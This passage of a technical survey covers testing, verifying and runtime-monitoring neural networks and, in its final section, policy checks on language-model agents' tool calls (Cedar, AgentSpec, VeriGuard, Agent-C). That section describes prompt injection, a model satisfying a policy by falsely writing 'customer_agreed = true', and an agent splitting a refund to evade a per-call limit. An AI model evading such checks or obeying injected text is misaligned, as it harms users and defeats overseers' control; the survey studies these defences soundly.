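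One entry, SuperSimple, shows how far basic techniques can go. It runs a standard attack, then makes one attempt to prove the property by calculating bounds on the network's outputs. Unlike the leading tools, it doesn't split hard problems into smaller ones. It came ninth of 13, but the ranking partly reflects how many benchmarks each tool could attempt. SuperSimple entered all 30, while nnenum, in eleventh place, entered only 12.

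SobolBox, which came twelfth, treats the network as a black box. It samples inputs and searches around the most extreme outputs. If no output comes close to violating a property, it reports that the property holds. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, so guessing "holds" raises a tool's score only if more than 15 in 16 guesses are right. Such an answer might be useful evidence about a pedestrian detector, but it doesn't prove that the property holds.

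Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a "holds" result is only as reliable as the verifier that produced it. This matters for the second-placed tool, vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code.

Even checking a counterexample depends on numerical tolerances. Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance on every condition, including the limits on the input. One tool could therefore prove a property while another reported a counterexample just outside the permitted input region, and both answers could count as correct. The 2026 rules require the input to meet its limits exactly. They still allow a small tolerance on the output. Suppose a property requires an output below 1, and a tool reports an input for which it calculates 1.00001. If the organisers' software calculates 0.99995 for the same input, the tool still gets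 its points because the two values differ by less than 0.0001, but the result can't count against a tool that proved the property.

The competition's results are weak evidence of how often networks fail, because the organisers and participants choose hard cases. For the vision transformers, the benchmark's developers removed almost every image on which an attack with 1,000 restarts succeeded, as well as those for which a basic method could easily prove the property. By contrast, about 18% of the cases in a benchmark with 100 classes of small images have known counterexamples, which its developers kept to catch verifiers that wrongly report "holds".

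### Comparing runs instead of knowing the answer

An attack still needs a property to check the outputs against. When nobody can say what a particular output should be, a test can compare the outputs of several runs. *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, 2022) presents Nomos, a language for writing requirements that relate several runs and a tool that turns them into tests.

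For models that predict whether offenders will commit another crime, one requirement is that additional felonies on a person's record should not lower the predicted risk. Nomos takes a person's record from the test data and makes a copy with between 1 and 10 additional felonies. It discards the pair if the new total exceeds 20; otherwise, it runs the model on both records. The oracle compares the two predictions but does not check whether either is correct.

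Other requirements need more runs. In a game where a trained controller lands a spacecraft on the moon, lowering the ground gives the controller more time and shouldn't reduce its chances of landing safely. Because the game contains random events, Nomos compares the number of successful landings in ten games on each terrain, using the same random seeds, so a violation consists of 20 games.

Christakis and colleagues ran 5,000 tests for each property and repeated the experiment ten times. The last column gives the average number of distinct violations for each model, totaled across its properties.

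| Model | Properties | Violated | Distinct violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending, neural network | 12 | 7 | 960 |
| Reoffending, decision tree | 12 | 6 | 295 |
| Credit, neural network | 10 | 6 | 295 |
| Credit, decision tree | 10 | 6 | 287 |
| Handwritten digits | 1 | 1 | 22 |
| Spoken commands | 1 | 1 | 14 |
| Hotel reviews | 4 | 4 | 3,288 |
| Moon landing | 2 | 2 | 3,459 |

The models violated 24 of the 30 properties. A verifier would report "violated" for both the digit model and the hotel review model, but the digit model failed in about 0.4% of tests and the hotel review model in at least 16%. The moon-landing controller failed in at least 34%, but this is weak evidence of how often it fails in ordinary games, because the starting positions came from a two-hour automated search rather than normal play.

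For four of the six properties without violations, the feature that the test changed hardly ever affected the model's output. A credit model that ignores the instalment rate will never respond to it in the wrong direction, so it satisfies the property trivially, as would a network that always returns 0.

Violations can also be useful in training. Christakis and colleagues trained the moon-landing controller ten times in the normal way and ten times with some games starting from positions that had caused violations. When they compared the best controller from each pair of runs, the second method produced fewer violations in eight of the ten pairs and a higher top score in nine.

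Since then, it has become possible to try to prove some of these relations. The 2026 competition included a benchmark of 50 monotonicity problems for ACAS Xu, written in VNN-LIB 2.0.

### Tests generated from written requirements

Nobody can define the precondition of "Always detect pedestrians" in pixels, and comparing runs doesn't solve that problem. *RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) leaves the precondition in English and uses an image generator to produce pictures that meet it, so only the postcondition has to be a formula.

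One of their requirements is based on Virginia's law against following another vehicle too closely. The network must not accelerate when another vehicle is within 10 metres ahead in the same lane. This is deliberately weaker than the law, which generally requires a gap of more than 10 metres and may require braking. A network that violates the requirement therefore breaks the law, but satisfying it doesn't guarantee that the network obeys the law.

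The method has three steps:

1. Software labels the training images with the terms used in the requirements, such as "within 10 metres". For driving scenes, it works from a graph of the vehicles and lanes. For animals, a vision-language model answers questions such as whether the animal has feathers.
2. For each requirement, the researchers fine-tune the image generator Flux on the training images that meet the precondition.
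3. The generator produces 1,000 new images. The network under test processes each one, and the oracle checks the postcondition, for example that the acceleration is not positive.

Mozumder and colleagues wrote 23 requirements for four image sets of digits, faces, simulated driving and animals. Across the first three sets, separate classifiers judged that 91.9% of the generated images met the requirements' preconditions, but the rate was only 82.3% among the driving scenes. The tests produced failures for 17 of the 19 requirements on these three sets. On the animal requirements, which only ask for a broad group such as "some kind of bird", three well-known classifiers passed between 93.7% and 99.5% of the tests.

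Two driving requirements produced no failures in ten rounds of 1,000 images. This suggests a failure rate below 0.03%, but only for images like those from the generator, which was trained on data from a single simulated town. To reveal such gaps, Mavridou and colleagues propose in *Fighting AI with AI* measuring which features, such as weather, a set of test images covers. They also propose generating test videos from temporal requirements, but have not yet reported experiments on either idea.

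### Is the model, the requirement or the image at fault?

A generated image may fail a test because the network is wrong, the requirement is wrong, or the image doesn't meet the precondition. To find out which, Mozumder and colleagues took the ten cases in which fewer than 90% of tests passed and had several people inspect 30 failing images from each. The inspectors judged all 300 images realistic, but the causes of the failures differed.

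One requirement was that the car should accelerate at a green light if no vehicle is within 10 metres ahead in its lane. In all 30 failing images, a vehicle was within 10 metres, so the network was right not to accelerate and the generator had got the distance wrong. The researchers removed pictures with a vehicle 16 to 25 metres ahead from the generator's training data and repeated the test. Only one image in 1,000 then failed, and it didn't meet the precondition either.

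Another requirement was that the car should slow down when a red or yellow light controls its lane. The failing images did show a red light, but it was far down the road. The requirement was too broad, and Mozumder and colleagues suggest limiting it to lights within 25 metres.

Other failures were clearly network errors, as when a classifier trained to recognise glasses failed on faces that plainly had them. The researchers suspected that gender played a part after looking at five failing and five passing images for each of two requirements. Those are far too few images to establish a cluster, but the suspicion gives testers a specific requirement to write next.

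Mozumder and colleagues report that false positives were below 11.5% for every requirement they inspected, but this is a share of all tests, not of failed tests. For the green-light requirement, the figure was 11.3% even though every failure they inspected was a false positive. They also counted failures at distant red lights as genuine, because those images met the precondition as written. Developers working through a list of failures would learn more from the share of failures that lead to a correction.

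Comparing several networks on the same image can save some of this inspection, because a failure they all share suggests a problem with the image or the labels, while a failure in only one suggests a problem with that network. When all three animal classifiers failed to recognise an insect, they often answered "daisy" or "cardoon". One such image showed a moth sitting on a daisy, so either the insect or the flower would be a reasonable label, but the networks can give only one. Only one classifier called some insects ticks, in one case when the picture clearly showed something else. The inference isn't certain, since networks trained on the same data can share a blind spot.

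Human labels aren't always reliable either. Mozumder and colleagues examined ten photographs labelled "glasses" and "wavy hair" that their own classifiers had rejected. One person had no glasses and four had no wavy hair. Where people disagree about the right label, any network will contradict someone's label, and Bensalem and colleagues point out that training cannot remove this part of the failure rate.

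When a test compares a model's outputs across runs, a violation doesn't show which output is wrong, and the assumed relation between them may be mistaken. For example, one of the hotel requirements is that adding another guest's negative comments to a review should not make the model rate it more positively. But if that guest wrote "nothing, we loved it" under negative comments, a more positive rating would be sensible.

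### Systems that see through a learned component

The harm a wrong answer does depends on the rest of the system. Suppose a car drives at 20 m/s towards a stationary truck that becomes visible at 60 m. Braking at 5 m/s², the car needs 40 m to stop. Its detector processes ten images a second, so the car moves 2 m between images. The detector can miss the truck in nine images in a row and the car can still stop 2 m short, but a tenth miss means a collision.

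If the detector misses the truck in 1% of images and the misses are independent, the probability of ten in a row is 10⁻²⁰. If it instead recognises 99% of trucks in every image and the other 1% in none, the failure rate per image is the same, but the car hits one truck in 100.

Falsification of the whole system accounts for such differences. The simulator produces the images, the detector and controller respond to them, and the search looks for inputs that lower the robustness value of a requirement such as "the distance to the truck stays above zero". Each attempt is slow because the simulator has to render every image. Compositional falsification narrows the search by first replacing the detector with a perfect one and then with one that detects nothing. If the car crashes with perfect detection, the detector's mistakes aren't the cause. If it stays safe without any detection, for example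 because the truck drives away in time, the detector's mistakes don't matter in that scenario. Only the remaining scenarios are worth searching for images that the real detector gets wrong.

Another approach replaces the slow simulation with a neural network that is easier to search for violations. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) describes how to train this network on data from a physical system and then search it with DNNF. The network may not match the system accurately, so a violation counts only if the original system reproduces it.

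A generator can also replace the camera. One benchmark in the 2026 competition concerns a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway from camera images. The benchmark connects this network to a second one that generates the image from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two values that vary the surroundings. A verifier or an attack then has to search only four dimensions instead of thousands of pixels, and any violation comes with a position and heading that an engineer can understand. The result applies only to images that the generator can produce, so if it cannot produce a wet taxiway, neither a proof nor a failed attack covers that case.

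## What happens when the assumptions behind the proof fail in operation?

An aircraft may encounter a wet taxiway even if nobody tested its network on one, and a proof that assumes dry ground doesn't cover that case. A monitor doesn't need to check a proved postcondition while the precondition holds. But nobody has proved that the precondition will hold in operation, so the monitor has to check it.

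### Turning assumptions into checks

For the car in front of the wall, each assumption in the proof corresponds to a check:

| The proof assumes that | The monitor checks that |
|---|---|
| the car starts in front of the wall | p > 0 when the controller starts |
| the controller runs at least every T seconds | the time t since the last decision is at most T |
| the car moves at the velocity the controller set | the new position is p + vt |

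The last check is a model monitor. ModelPlex derives it in the same way as a controller monitor, but from the whole cycle, including the motion. Suppose the car is at 10 m and the controller sets a velocity of −10 m/s. Half a second later, the car should be at 5 m. If it is at 4.4 m instead, perhaps because the road slopes, its motion has violated the model, even though it hasn't hit anything. The monitor should report the violation now because the controller uses the same physics to calculate which velocities are safe next.

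To check other assumptions, a monitor has to keep some records. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025), a study of the assumptions behind guarantees for software-controlled physical systems, describes a safety proof that holds only if at most k of any m consecutive measurements go missing. A monitor can check this by counting how many of the last m measurements are missing. Assumptions about neural networks are often harder to check. In the few cases where researchers stated any, they typically described properties fixed in training, such as a limit on how steeply the network's output can change. A monitor can't confirm such a limit by watching a single run.

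### When sensors are imprecise

On a real car, the check "the new position is p + vt" would fail almost every time, because no sensor is exact. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) replaces it with a weaker check, in which the monitor tests whether any possible true positions close enough to the measured ones fit the model. Imprecise actuators are handled similarly. If a car's wheels may slip by a limited amount, the monitor checks whether some slip within that limit would explain the observed motion.

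Suppose the sensor is wrong by at most 0.1 m and the controller has set v = 0. The car should stay still, so two consecutive measurements can differ by up to 0.2 m. A monitor that compares only consecutive measurements would miss a car that rolls 0.1 m towards the wall in every cycle. Starting 10 m away, with two cycles a second, the car would reach the wall after 50 seconds without triggering an alarm.

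A better monitor keeps a range of possible true positions and narrows it with every measurement:

| Measured position (m) | Range from this measurement alone | Range that fits all measurements |
|---|---|---|
| 10.0 | 9.9 to 10.1 | 9.9 to 10.1 |
| 9.9 | 9.8 to 10.0 | 9.9 to 10.0 |
| 9.8 | 9.7 to 9.9 | 9.9 |
| 9.7 | 9.6 to 9.8 | none |

No single position fits all four measurements, so the monitor reports a violation at the fourth, after the car has rolled 0.3 m. For a moving car, the monitor also shifts the range of possible positions by the distance the model predicts. It stores only the two ends of the range, so it doesn't need more memory as the run gets longer.

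The monitor accepts a measurement if *some* possible true position fits the model, but the controller must choose a velocity that is safe for *every* possible true position. With the simpler monitor, the controller's safety margin would also have to cover undetected drift. Mitsch and Platzer show that this drift can reach 2Δ(n + 1) after n steps, where Δ is the largest sensor error. For Δ = 0.1 m, that is 2.2 m after ten steps, which would leave the car little room to move.

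In simulations with random disturbances and perfect sensors, the monitors classified every step correctly. With imprecise sensors, 6% of the steps that the water-tank monitor accepted actually deviated from the model, and it raised a false alarm on 7% of the acceptable steps. For a train controller, the figures were 0% and 2%. Some of these errors are unavoidable, because a deviation smaller than the sensor error can look like noise. The proof also assumes that sensor error never exceeds its stated bound, so a broken sensor would need a separate check.

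### Learning after the model turns out to be wrong

A model monitor can report that the physics is wrong, but it doesn't provide a better model. The highway study had to relax this check because its simulator deviated from the model so often. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, start with several models instead, each with its own safety proof and monitors. At each step, their algorithm does the following:

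1. It removes every model whose model monitor rejects the latest observation.
2. It finds the actions that the controller monitors of all the remaining models accept.
3. It lets the learning program choose one of these actions.

Suppose a car travels at 10 m/s and has three models of its braking. Its brakes should slow it by 5 m/s², but they might achieve only 3 m/s² on a wet road and 1 m/s² on ice. The car would need 10 m, 16.7 m or 50 m to stop, respectively. Until it can rule out a model, it must keep 50 m from any obstacle. If it brakes and slows by 3 m/s², it can discard the other two models and approach to just over 16.7 m. Fulton and Platzer also present a version that prioritizes safe actions likely to rule out a model, so a car might brake early to find out how slippery the road is.

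Fulton and Platzer describe updates that change a model and its proof together, so engineers don't have to write every model from scratch. One update adds a disturbance to the equations of motion and tightens the controller's conditions to compensate. Another makes a stationary obstacle move in a circle and requires the robot to avoid the whole circle.

In a simulation of adaptive cruise control, where an unknown factor changed the effect of each acceleration command, the new algorithm had no crashes over 1,000 training episodes. Justified speculative control, the older method, had 204. This is a fair demonstration of the idea, but both the experiments and the safety theorem assume that the correct model is among the candidates.

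If the road is worse than any model allows, the observations will eventually rule out every model. The published algorithm permits an action if it is safe under every remaining model. When no models remain, every action meets that condition, so the algorithm permits any action. An engineer using this algorithm would have to make the system treat an empty set of models as an alarm and switch to a fallback.

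### Guarding an assumption about a perception network

These methods get the car's position from a sensor with a known maximum error. When a network estimates the position from a camera image, no such limit is usually known. According to *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), traditional safety monitors often assume that these estimates are reliable. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* similarly found that assumptions about perception are less common with safety guarantees than with feasibility or performance guarantees.

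In assume-guarantee reasoning, as in the crosswind example, engineers state an explicit assumption about the network and prove the rest of the system safe under it. They then have to show separately that the network satisfies the assumption.

In *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) apply this to a car that must stop within three seconds of a traffic light turning red. The brakes and the ordinary software can meet a contract that begins "if the network's output is red". That leaves the assumption that the network outputs "red" when the light is red, but nobody can define a red light in pixels. They propose using regions around groups of similar training examples, in which a verifier has proved that the network always gives the right label. At run time, a guard checks whether each new input lies in one of these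 regions. If it doesn't, the system takes a fail-safe action.

From about 2.7 million labelled inputs for the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, the region method produced 177 regions with a proof. In 125 of them the network always gives the right advisory, and in the other 52 it never gives one particular wrong advisory. The partial guarantees can be useful, since a car that mistakes a green light for yellow is much less dangerous than one that mistakes red for green. The driving example was not tested experimentally. For camera images, the guard would probably reject most of what the car sees, because such regions contain so few real photographs.

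### Deriving the assumption from the rest of the system

In later work, the assumption comes from what the rest of the system needs. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) study TaxiNet, a network that guides an aircraft along a taxiway. From each camera image, it estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the line and never turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

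The method analyses the controller and the aircraft's motion without the network:

1. It checks that the aircraft stays safe if every estimate is correct. If it doesn't, the fault lies in the controller.
2. It then allows the network to return any estimate at any time, and finds the sequences of estimates that can lead to a violation.
3. It removes those sequences. The remaining ones form the weakest assumption, which every network that keeps the aircraft safe satisfies.

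In the simplest version, the network has nine possible outputs, one for each combination of three position ranges and three heading ranges. If the aircraft is between 2.7 and 8 m to the right of the line and has turned more than 11.66 degrees further right, the only safe command is to turn left. The controller turns left for three of the nine estimates, so the assumption allows the network to return any of these three. One of them places the aircraft near the centre line, which is wrong but harmless. The assumption can therefore also serve as a test oracle that accepts errors that don't affect safety. An ordinary accuracy test would count two of the three estimates as errors.

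The generated monitor is small, even when the system is not:

| Possible outputs of the network | States in the model of controller and aircraft | States in the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 99 | 7 |
| 303 | 92,709 | 301 |

Generating the larger monitor took 82 seconds. Its size doesn't depend on the number of neurons, because the analysis never looks inside the network.

The monitor receives only the network's estimates, because the aircraft's true position is unknown. It infers the position from the starting point and the commands given since. The smaller monitor's seven states correspond to seven combinations of position and heading. This inference works in the model, where each command has exactly one effect. On a real taxiway, a gust of wind could push the aircraft somewhere else, and the monitor would judge later estimates against the wrong position. A model monitor could detect this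 only with another source for the position, such as GPS.

A model checker confirmed that the modelled aircraft never violates either requirement when the monitor can stop it. But the monitor may stop it very often. When the aircraft needs to turn left, about 26% of the estimates from one version of the network would trigger an alarm, based on its published error rates and assuming that errors in position and heading are independent. An aircraft that starts on the centre line, heading straight, has about an 8% chance of an alarm by its second estimate. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated that this chance approaches 100% as the run gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network.

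Once the network violates the assumption, the proof no longer applies and doesn't show how likely an accident is. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) replaces the network with a table giving the probability of each estimate in each true state. It also distinguishes between lighting conditions, because TaxiNet performs very differently in bright and dark conditions. The probability of leaving the taxiway can then be calculated, but its accuracy depends on the images used to build the table.

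### Estimating the assumption from data

Sometimes nobody can write down an assumption. A monitor can then compare new inputs with past data. Wu and colleagues, for example, compare the neuron values a new input produces with the ranges from past correct and incorrect decisions.

These ranges can include combinations of values unlike any that were recorded. In an example from Wu and colleagues, five recorded pairs of values fit into a box that runs from 0.1 to 1.0 in one direction and from 0.2 to 1.0 in the other. The box includes (0.8, 0.8), although none of the recorded pairs is close to it. They therefore group similar values first and draw a box around each group. The two boxes in the example cover only an eighth of the original area and exclude (0.8, 0.8). Smaller boxes let fewer strange inputs through, but they also reject more inputs that the network would have handled correctly.

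A monitor can also use a learned precondition, a rule extracted from the network that indicates when the network is likely to be wrong. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) extracted such rules for TaxiNet. Each rule is a condition on neuron values that tends to accompany an error of more than 1 m in position or 5 degrees in heading. If an image meets one of these conditions, the monitor rejects it and the camera takes another.

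They tested the guard on 11,108 images:

| | All images | Images the guard accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Number of images | 11,108 | 9,125 |
| Position in the right range | 62.39% | 65.78% |
| Heading in the right range | 69.99% | 76% |

In the detailed results, the network put 3,333 headings in the wrong range, and the guard rejected only 1,143 of those images, so it missed about two thirds of these failures. It also rejected 840 images whose headings the network had put in the right range, about 11% of such images, though an error in position may have justified some of those rejections. The guard made the modelled aircraft safer, but about a third of the position estimates it accepted were still in the wrong range.

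The guarantee from such a monitor is also weaker than a proof. Bensalem and colleagues consider an absolute guarantee infeasible for learned components in an uncertain environment, so they propose a statistical one. Like the limit derived from 3,000 passed tests, it holds only while inputs occur as often as they did in the data. The TaxiNet analysis likewise assumes a fixed distribution of images. When conditions change, engineers need the monitor most, but its measured error rates may no longer apply.

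More varied data helps only partly. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception*, emphasise the role of data from outside the conditions in which the network is supposed to work. But engineers who tune a monitor to recognise fog still don't know whether it will recognise smoke.

Finding out afterwards can be difficult too. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, explains that the right answers are often unavailable in operation. Engineers therefore watch for drift, a change in the distribution of inputs or predictions, instead of measuring accuracy. This can raise false alarms and also miss real problems. The images a detector receives may all become slightly darker without causing any mistakes, while a new kind of vehicle could cause serious mistakes and hardly affect the distribution.

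Learned representations can also supply the basic statements of a temporal formula. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) defines such statements over embeddings, the lists of numbers a network produces from its observations. For example, a formula can require that a robot's gripper, once it holds an object, not drop it before reaching a deposit box. As with the rover's traffic cone, the verdict is only as reliable as the learned representation, which here must distinguish a held object from a dropped one.

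These error rates no longer apply if an attacker controls the monitor's inputs. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), which concerns learned controllers in mobile phone networks, cites an earlier bound on the risk of failure that accounts for a monitor's missed failures, false alarms and delay. That bound treats the monitor's errors as random, but an attacker can deliberately make the monitor miss a critical failure.

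### What an alarm must lead to

An alarm prevents an accident only if a safe fallback exists and there is still time to use it. A controller monitor acts before a command takes effect, but a model monitor can react only after the physical world has deviated from the model. Mitsch and Platzer proved that a fallback can still keep the system safe if it takes over from the last state that agreed with the model and the motion follows the model from then on. Both conditions are hard to meet. For example, if an alarm shows that the brakes are weaker than the proof assumed, a fallback that relies on braking may fail for the same reason.

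Waiting for more evidence also takes time. The TaxiNet guard can reject several images in a row before the system gives up and stops the aircraft. It rejects 17.9% of images, so the chance of ten rejections in a row would be about 3 in 100 million if they were independent, but low sun could spoil all ten images. The analysis also assumes that the aircraft doesn't move before the camera takes another image. If the aircraft taxis at 5 m/s and the camera takes ten images a second, the aircraft travels 5 m during ten attempts, which is a lot when the limit is 8 m from the centre line.

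When failures are rare, a monitor can raise many more false alarms than real ones. Suppose a car's network processes ten images a second and gets one in 1,000 wrong. Its monitor catches 90% of the mistakes but also rejects 1% of the images that the network gets right. In an hour, the network makes 36 mistakes. The monitor catches about 32 of them and raises about 360 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 12 is real. An emergency stop at every alarm would make the car unusable and create new dangers. Requiring five alarms in a row before stopping would prevent many false stops, but at 20 m/s the car would travel about 10 m while it waited.

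Bensalem and colleagues point out that a monitor that rejects every input makes any network safe, but the system then performs badly. Evaluating a monitor therefore requires its rate of false alarms as well as its rate of missed failures, both measured under the conditions in which the system will operate.

The response can depend on the alarm. Bensalem and colleagues suggest ignoring a mistake that doesn't affect the control decision, switching to a simpler controller when it does, and using the recorded case to improve the design. For TaxiNet, Păsăreanu and colleagues mention slowing down or notifying an operator after repeated rejections. Slowing down disrupts operation much less than an emergency stop if the alarm is false, and it gives the system more time if the alarm is real.

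## Can contracts and policies check language-model agents?

The learned components discussed so far return a speed, a position or a label, which a formula can refer to directly. A large language model returns text, and nobody can write a formula that separates acceptable from unacceptable text. But a language-model agent, a program in which such a model works on a task with software tools, acts through tool calls. To pay a refund, for example, the model has to write a call that names a tool and supplies its arguments, and ordinary software then runs the tool. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues for checking the call before the tool runs. Rules in the model's instructions are easier to get around, because the model doesn't reliably distinguish instructions from data. In a prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides a command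 in an email or web page that the agent will read, and the model may obey it.

### A contract for a refund tool

A call such as process_refund(order = "W1042", amount = 120) has typed arguments and a definite effect, so it can have an ordinary contract. The precondition might require that the logged-in user is allowed to give refunds and that the amount is at most $500. The postcondition might require that the shop's records show a refund of exactly $120 on that order and no change to any other order.

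AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives a precondition of this kind in Cedar, an open-source language for access rules that AWS developed. Only a user called John may process refunds, and only of $500 or less. Slightly simplified, the policy is:

```
permit (principal, action == "process_refund", resource)
when { principal.username == "John" && input.amount < 500 };
```

The policy permits the call if John is logged in and the model requests $120. It denies a request for $900, and it denies any amount if Mary is logged in. The result is the same whether the model read the shop's rules carefully or fell for a prompt injection, because the formula doesn't include the text that led to the call. The policy also denies a request for exactly $500, which the English rule allows, because the formula uses < instead of ≤. This mismatch appears in AWS's documentation.

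The username comes from the login token, which the model can't alter. The amount comes from the model's call, which does no harm because the tool pays out the same number that the policy checked. An argument that only reports a fact would be much less reliable. If the tool had an argument "customer_agreed" and the policy required it to be true, the model could satisfy the policy by writing "true" even if the customer hadn't agreed.

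Cedar evaluates the request before the tool runs, so it can check only the precondition. To check the postcondition, a developer could wrap the tool, as with the sorting routine, and compare the shop's records before and after the call.

### How AWS built Cedar

A Cedar policy either permits or forbids requests. A mistake in the authorizer, the program that applies the policies, could undermine every policy. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team checked Cedar by writing its main parts twice.

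They wrote one version in Lean, a programming language that can also express theorems and check their proofs. It has 1,673 lines. The production version, in the language Rust, has 15,693, including optimisations, detailed error messages and a parser that the Lean version lacks. They proved seven properties of the Lean version:

- The authorizer refuses a request if any forbid policy applies.
- It refuses a request if no permit policy applies.
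- If it allows a request, at least one permit policy applies.
- The order of the policies and any duplicates don't affect the decision.
- To save time, Cedar can evaluate only the policies relevant to a request. Leaving out the others never changes the decision.
- If the validator, which checks policies before use, accepts a policy, evaluating it never causes a type error, such as comparing two users with "<".
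- Every function finishes.

These theorems cover every possible policy and request, but customers run the Rust code. Disselkoen and colleagues judged that the tools for proving Rust code correct were not yet good enough. They also decided against deploying code generated from Lean, because it would have been hard to debug and few developers know Lean.

The Lean version serves as a test oracle for the Rust code. In differential random testing, a program generates a policy, some data and a request, runs both versions on them and reports any difference. These tests run for six hours a day and usually cover millions of inputs. The Lean version is fast enough for this, taking a median of 6 microseconds per decision compared with 10 for the Rust code.

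Generating useful inputs took more work because random policies mostly refer to users and attributes that don't exist, so they would mainly test the error handling. One generator creates a schema, data that fit it, and then policies and requests about those data. Even so, 35.5% of the conditions in a typical run were simply "true" or "false". Another generator reduced this share to 9.7%.

Differential testing found 10 bugs. Another 11 were found by testing properties that don't need the Lean version, such as whether printing a policy and reading it back gives the same policy. In one case, the Rust code accepted octal numbers in network addresses and the Lean version didn't. This could matter for security, because 010.0.0.1 means 8.0.0.1 in octal but looks like 10.0.0.1. In another case, the Lean version wrongly rejected the valid address "::". The two versions also measured string length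 differently, and the team eventually dropped the string-length feature because it would have confused users. The seven theorems could not have exposed these problems, because none concerns addresses or string lengths.

The proof work exposed four bugs, all in the validator. One made the validator run forever on certain inputs. Random testing had missed this bug because such inputs are extremely rare. Disselkoen and colleagues list eight other bugs that their tests missed. One of these was in the Rust code for "in", the operator that tests whether a user belongs to a group.

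### Permitting and refusing an agent's calls

AWS announced in *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) that customers could use such policies for their agents. The agents call their tools through a gateway, which blocks every call that no policy permits. The gateway also hides from the model any tool whose calls it would always block.

Administrators can describe a policy in English and have a language model translate it into Cedar. A solver then looks for mistakes. This is possible because Cedar's designers, as they explain in *Cedar* (2024), kept the language simple enough for an exact translation into logic. AWS gives examples of what the analysis can find:

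- A policy permits refunds only if the customer's tier is both gold and platinum, so it permits nothing.
- A policy permits a discount if the order has at least 100 items or fewer than 100, so it permits everything.
- One policy permits refunds below $100 for gold customers, but another forbids refunds below $500 for the same customers, so the first has no effect.
- An administrator changes an exception from "limited editions" to "limited editions in orders of more than 200". The extra condition looks stricter, but the new policy permits an order of 73 limited-edition items that the old one refused.

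None of these checks would catch the wrong sign in the refund policy, because the policy permits some requests, refuses others and contradicts nothing. The solver can compare two formal policies, but the correct version of this one exists only as an English sentence.

### What should follow a refusal?

A monitor for a car needs a fallback such as braking. A monitor for an agent can often refuse a call safely, but this may leave the task unfinished. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a rule language that lets the user choose how the monitor responds. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and an action. One example rule is triggered before any money transfer and asks the user to confirm if the recipient is not a family member. A rule can also stop the agent, run a predefined action or make the model reconsider.

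Wang and colleagues tested rules for a robot in a simulated home. Without the rules, it carried out up to 79% of dangerous instructions, depending on the type of danger. With them, it carried out none, while its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. In another experiment, an agent tried to run programs for 422 of 750 risky requests. The rules flagged 333 of these programs, about one in six of which the researchers judged harmless. Of the 89 programs the rules let through, 58 didn't contain the requested fault. The researchers had written the rules by hand from the benchmark's descriptions of the risks, so these results show that the rule language can express suitable rules, but not that the rules would catch unfamiliar dangers.

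Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, compared five responses on a benchmark of attacks against agents, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Response to a violation | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| End the task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the whole action | 0% | 38.1% |
| Block only the suspicious tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
| Explain the violation and ask for a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
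| Block the call and ask for a new plan | 0% | 63.3% |

Explaining the violation helps the agent finish its task, but an explanation alone doesn't stop an agent that ignores it.

### Policies as verified code

VeriGuard can also produce the policy. A language model turns a request in English into a Python function that checks the agent's actions, together with a contract for that function. The system resolves ambiguities, if possible by asking the user, and runs automatically generated tests. Nagini, a verifier for Python, then tries to prove that the function satisfies the contract. If the proof fails, the language model gets the error and revises its work.

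With VeriGuard, no attack succeeded against agents based on any of four language models. Without a defence, between 50% and 64% succeeded on average. A much simpler guardrail, which just asks a language model whether each action complies with the policy, also stopped every attack, but agents completed more of their tasks with VeriGuard, by 12 to 23 percentage points. When Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's components one at a time, the attack success rate reached 0% before they added the formal proof. The benchmark therefore provides no evidence that the proof prevents attacks, though the proof might help against attacks that the benchmark doesn't contain.

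The proof also can't show that the function does what the user asked, because a language model wrote both the function and the contract from the same English request. If both contained the same misreading of the request, the proof would still succeed. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that a user has to check the contract by hand.

### Rules about earlier calls

John's agent can get around the refund limit by splitting a $900 refund, which the policy refuses, into two of $450. The policy permits both because each decision depends only on the current call and the caller's identity. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, the call's inputs are the only context available to these policies.

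*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, whose rules can refer to the whole sequence of calls. For example, a shop's rule might let the agent retrieve an order only if an earlier call identified the customer and the order belongs to that customer. Agent-C records every call and its result. When the model writes a new call, an SMT solver, which determines whether a set of conditions can all be true together, checks whether any continuation of the record that starts with that call could satisfy the rules. If none could, the verdict would be "violated", so Agent-C discards the call before it runs and makes the model write another.

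The researchers tested Agent-C on τ-bench, in which simulated customers contact a shop or an airline. The results for two leading models of late 2025 were:

| | Conformance to the rules, unguarded | With Agent-C | Tasks completed within the rules, unguarded | With Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
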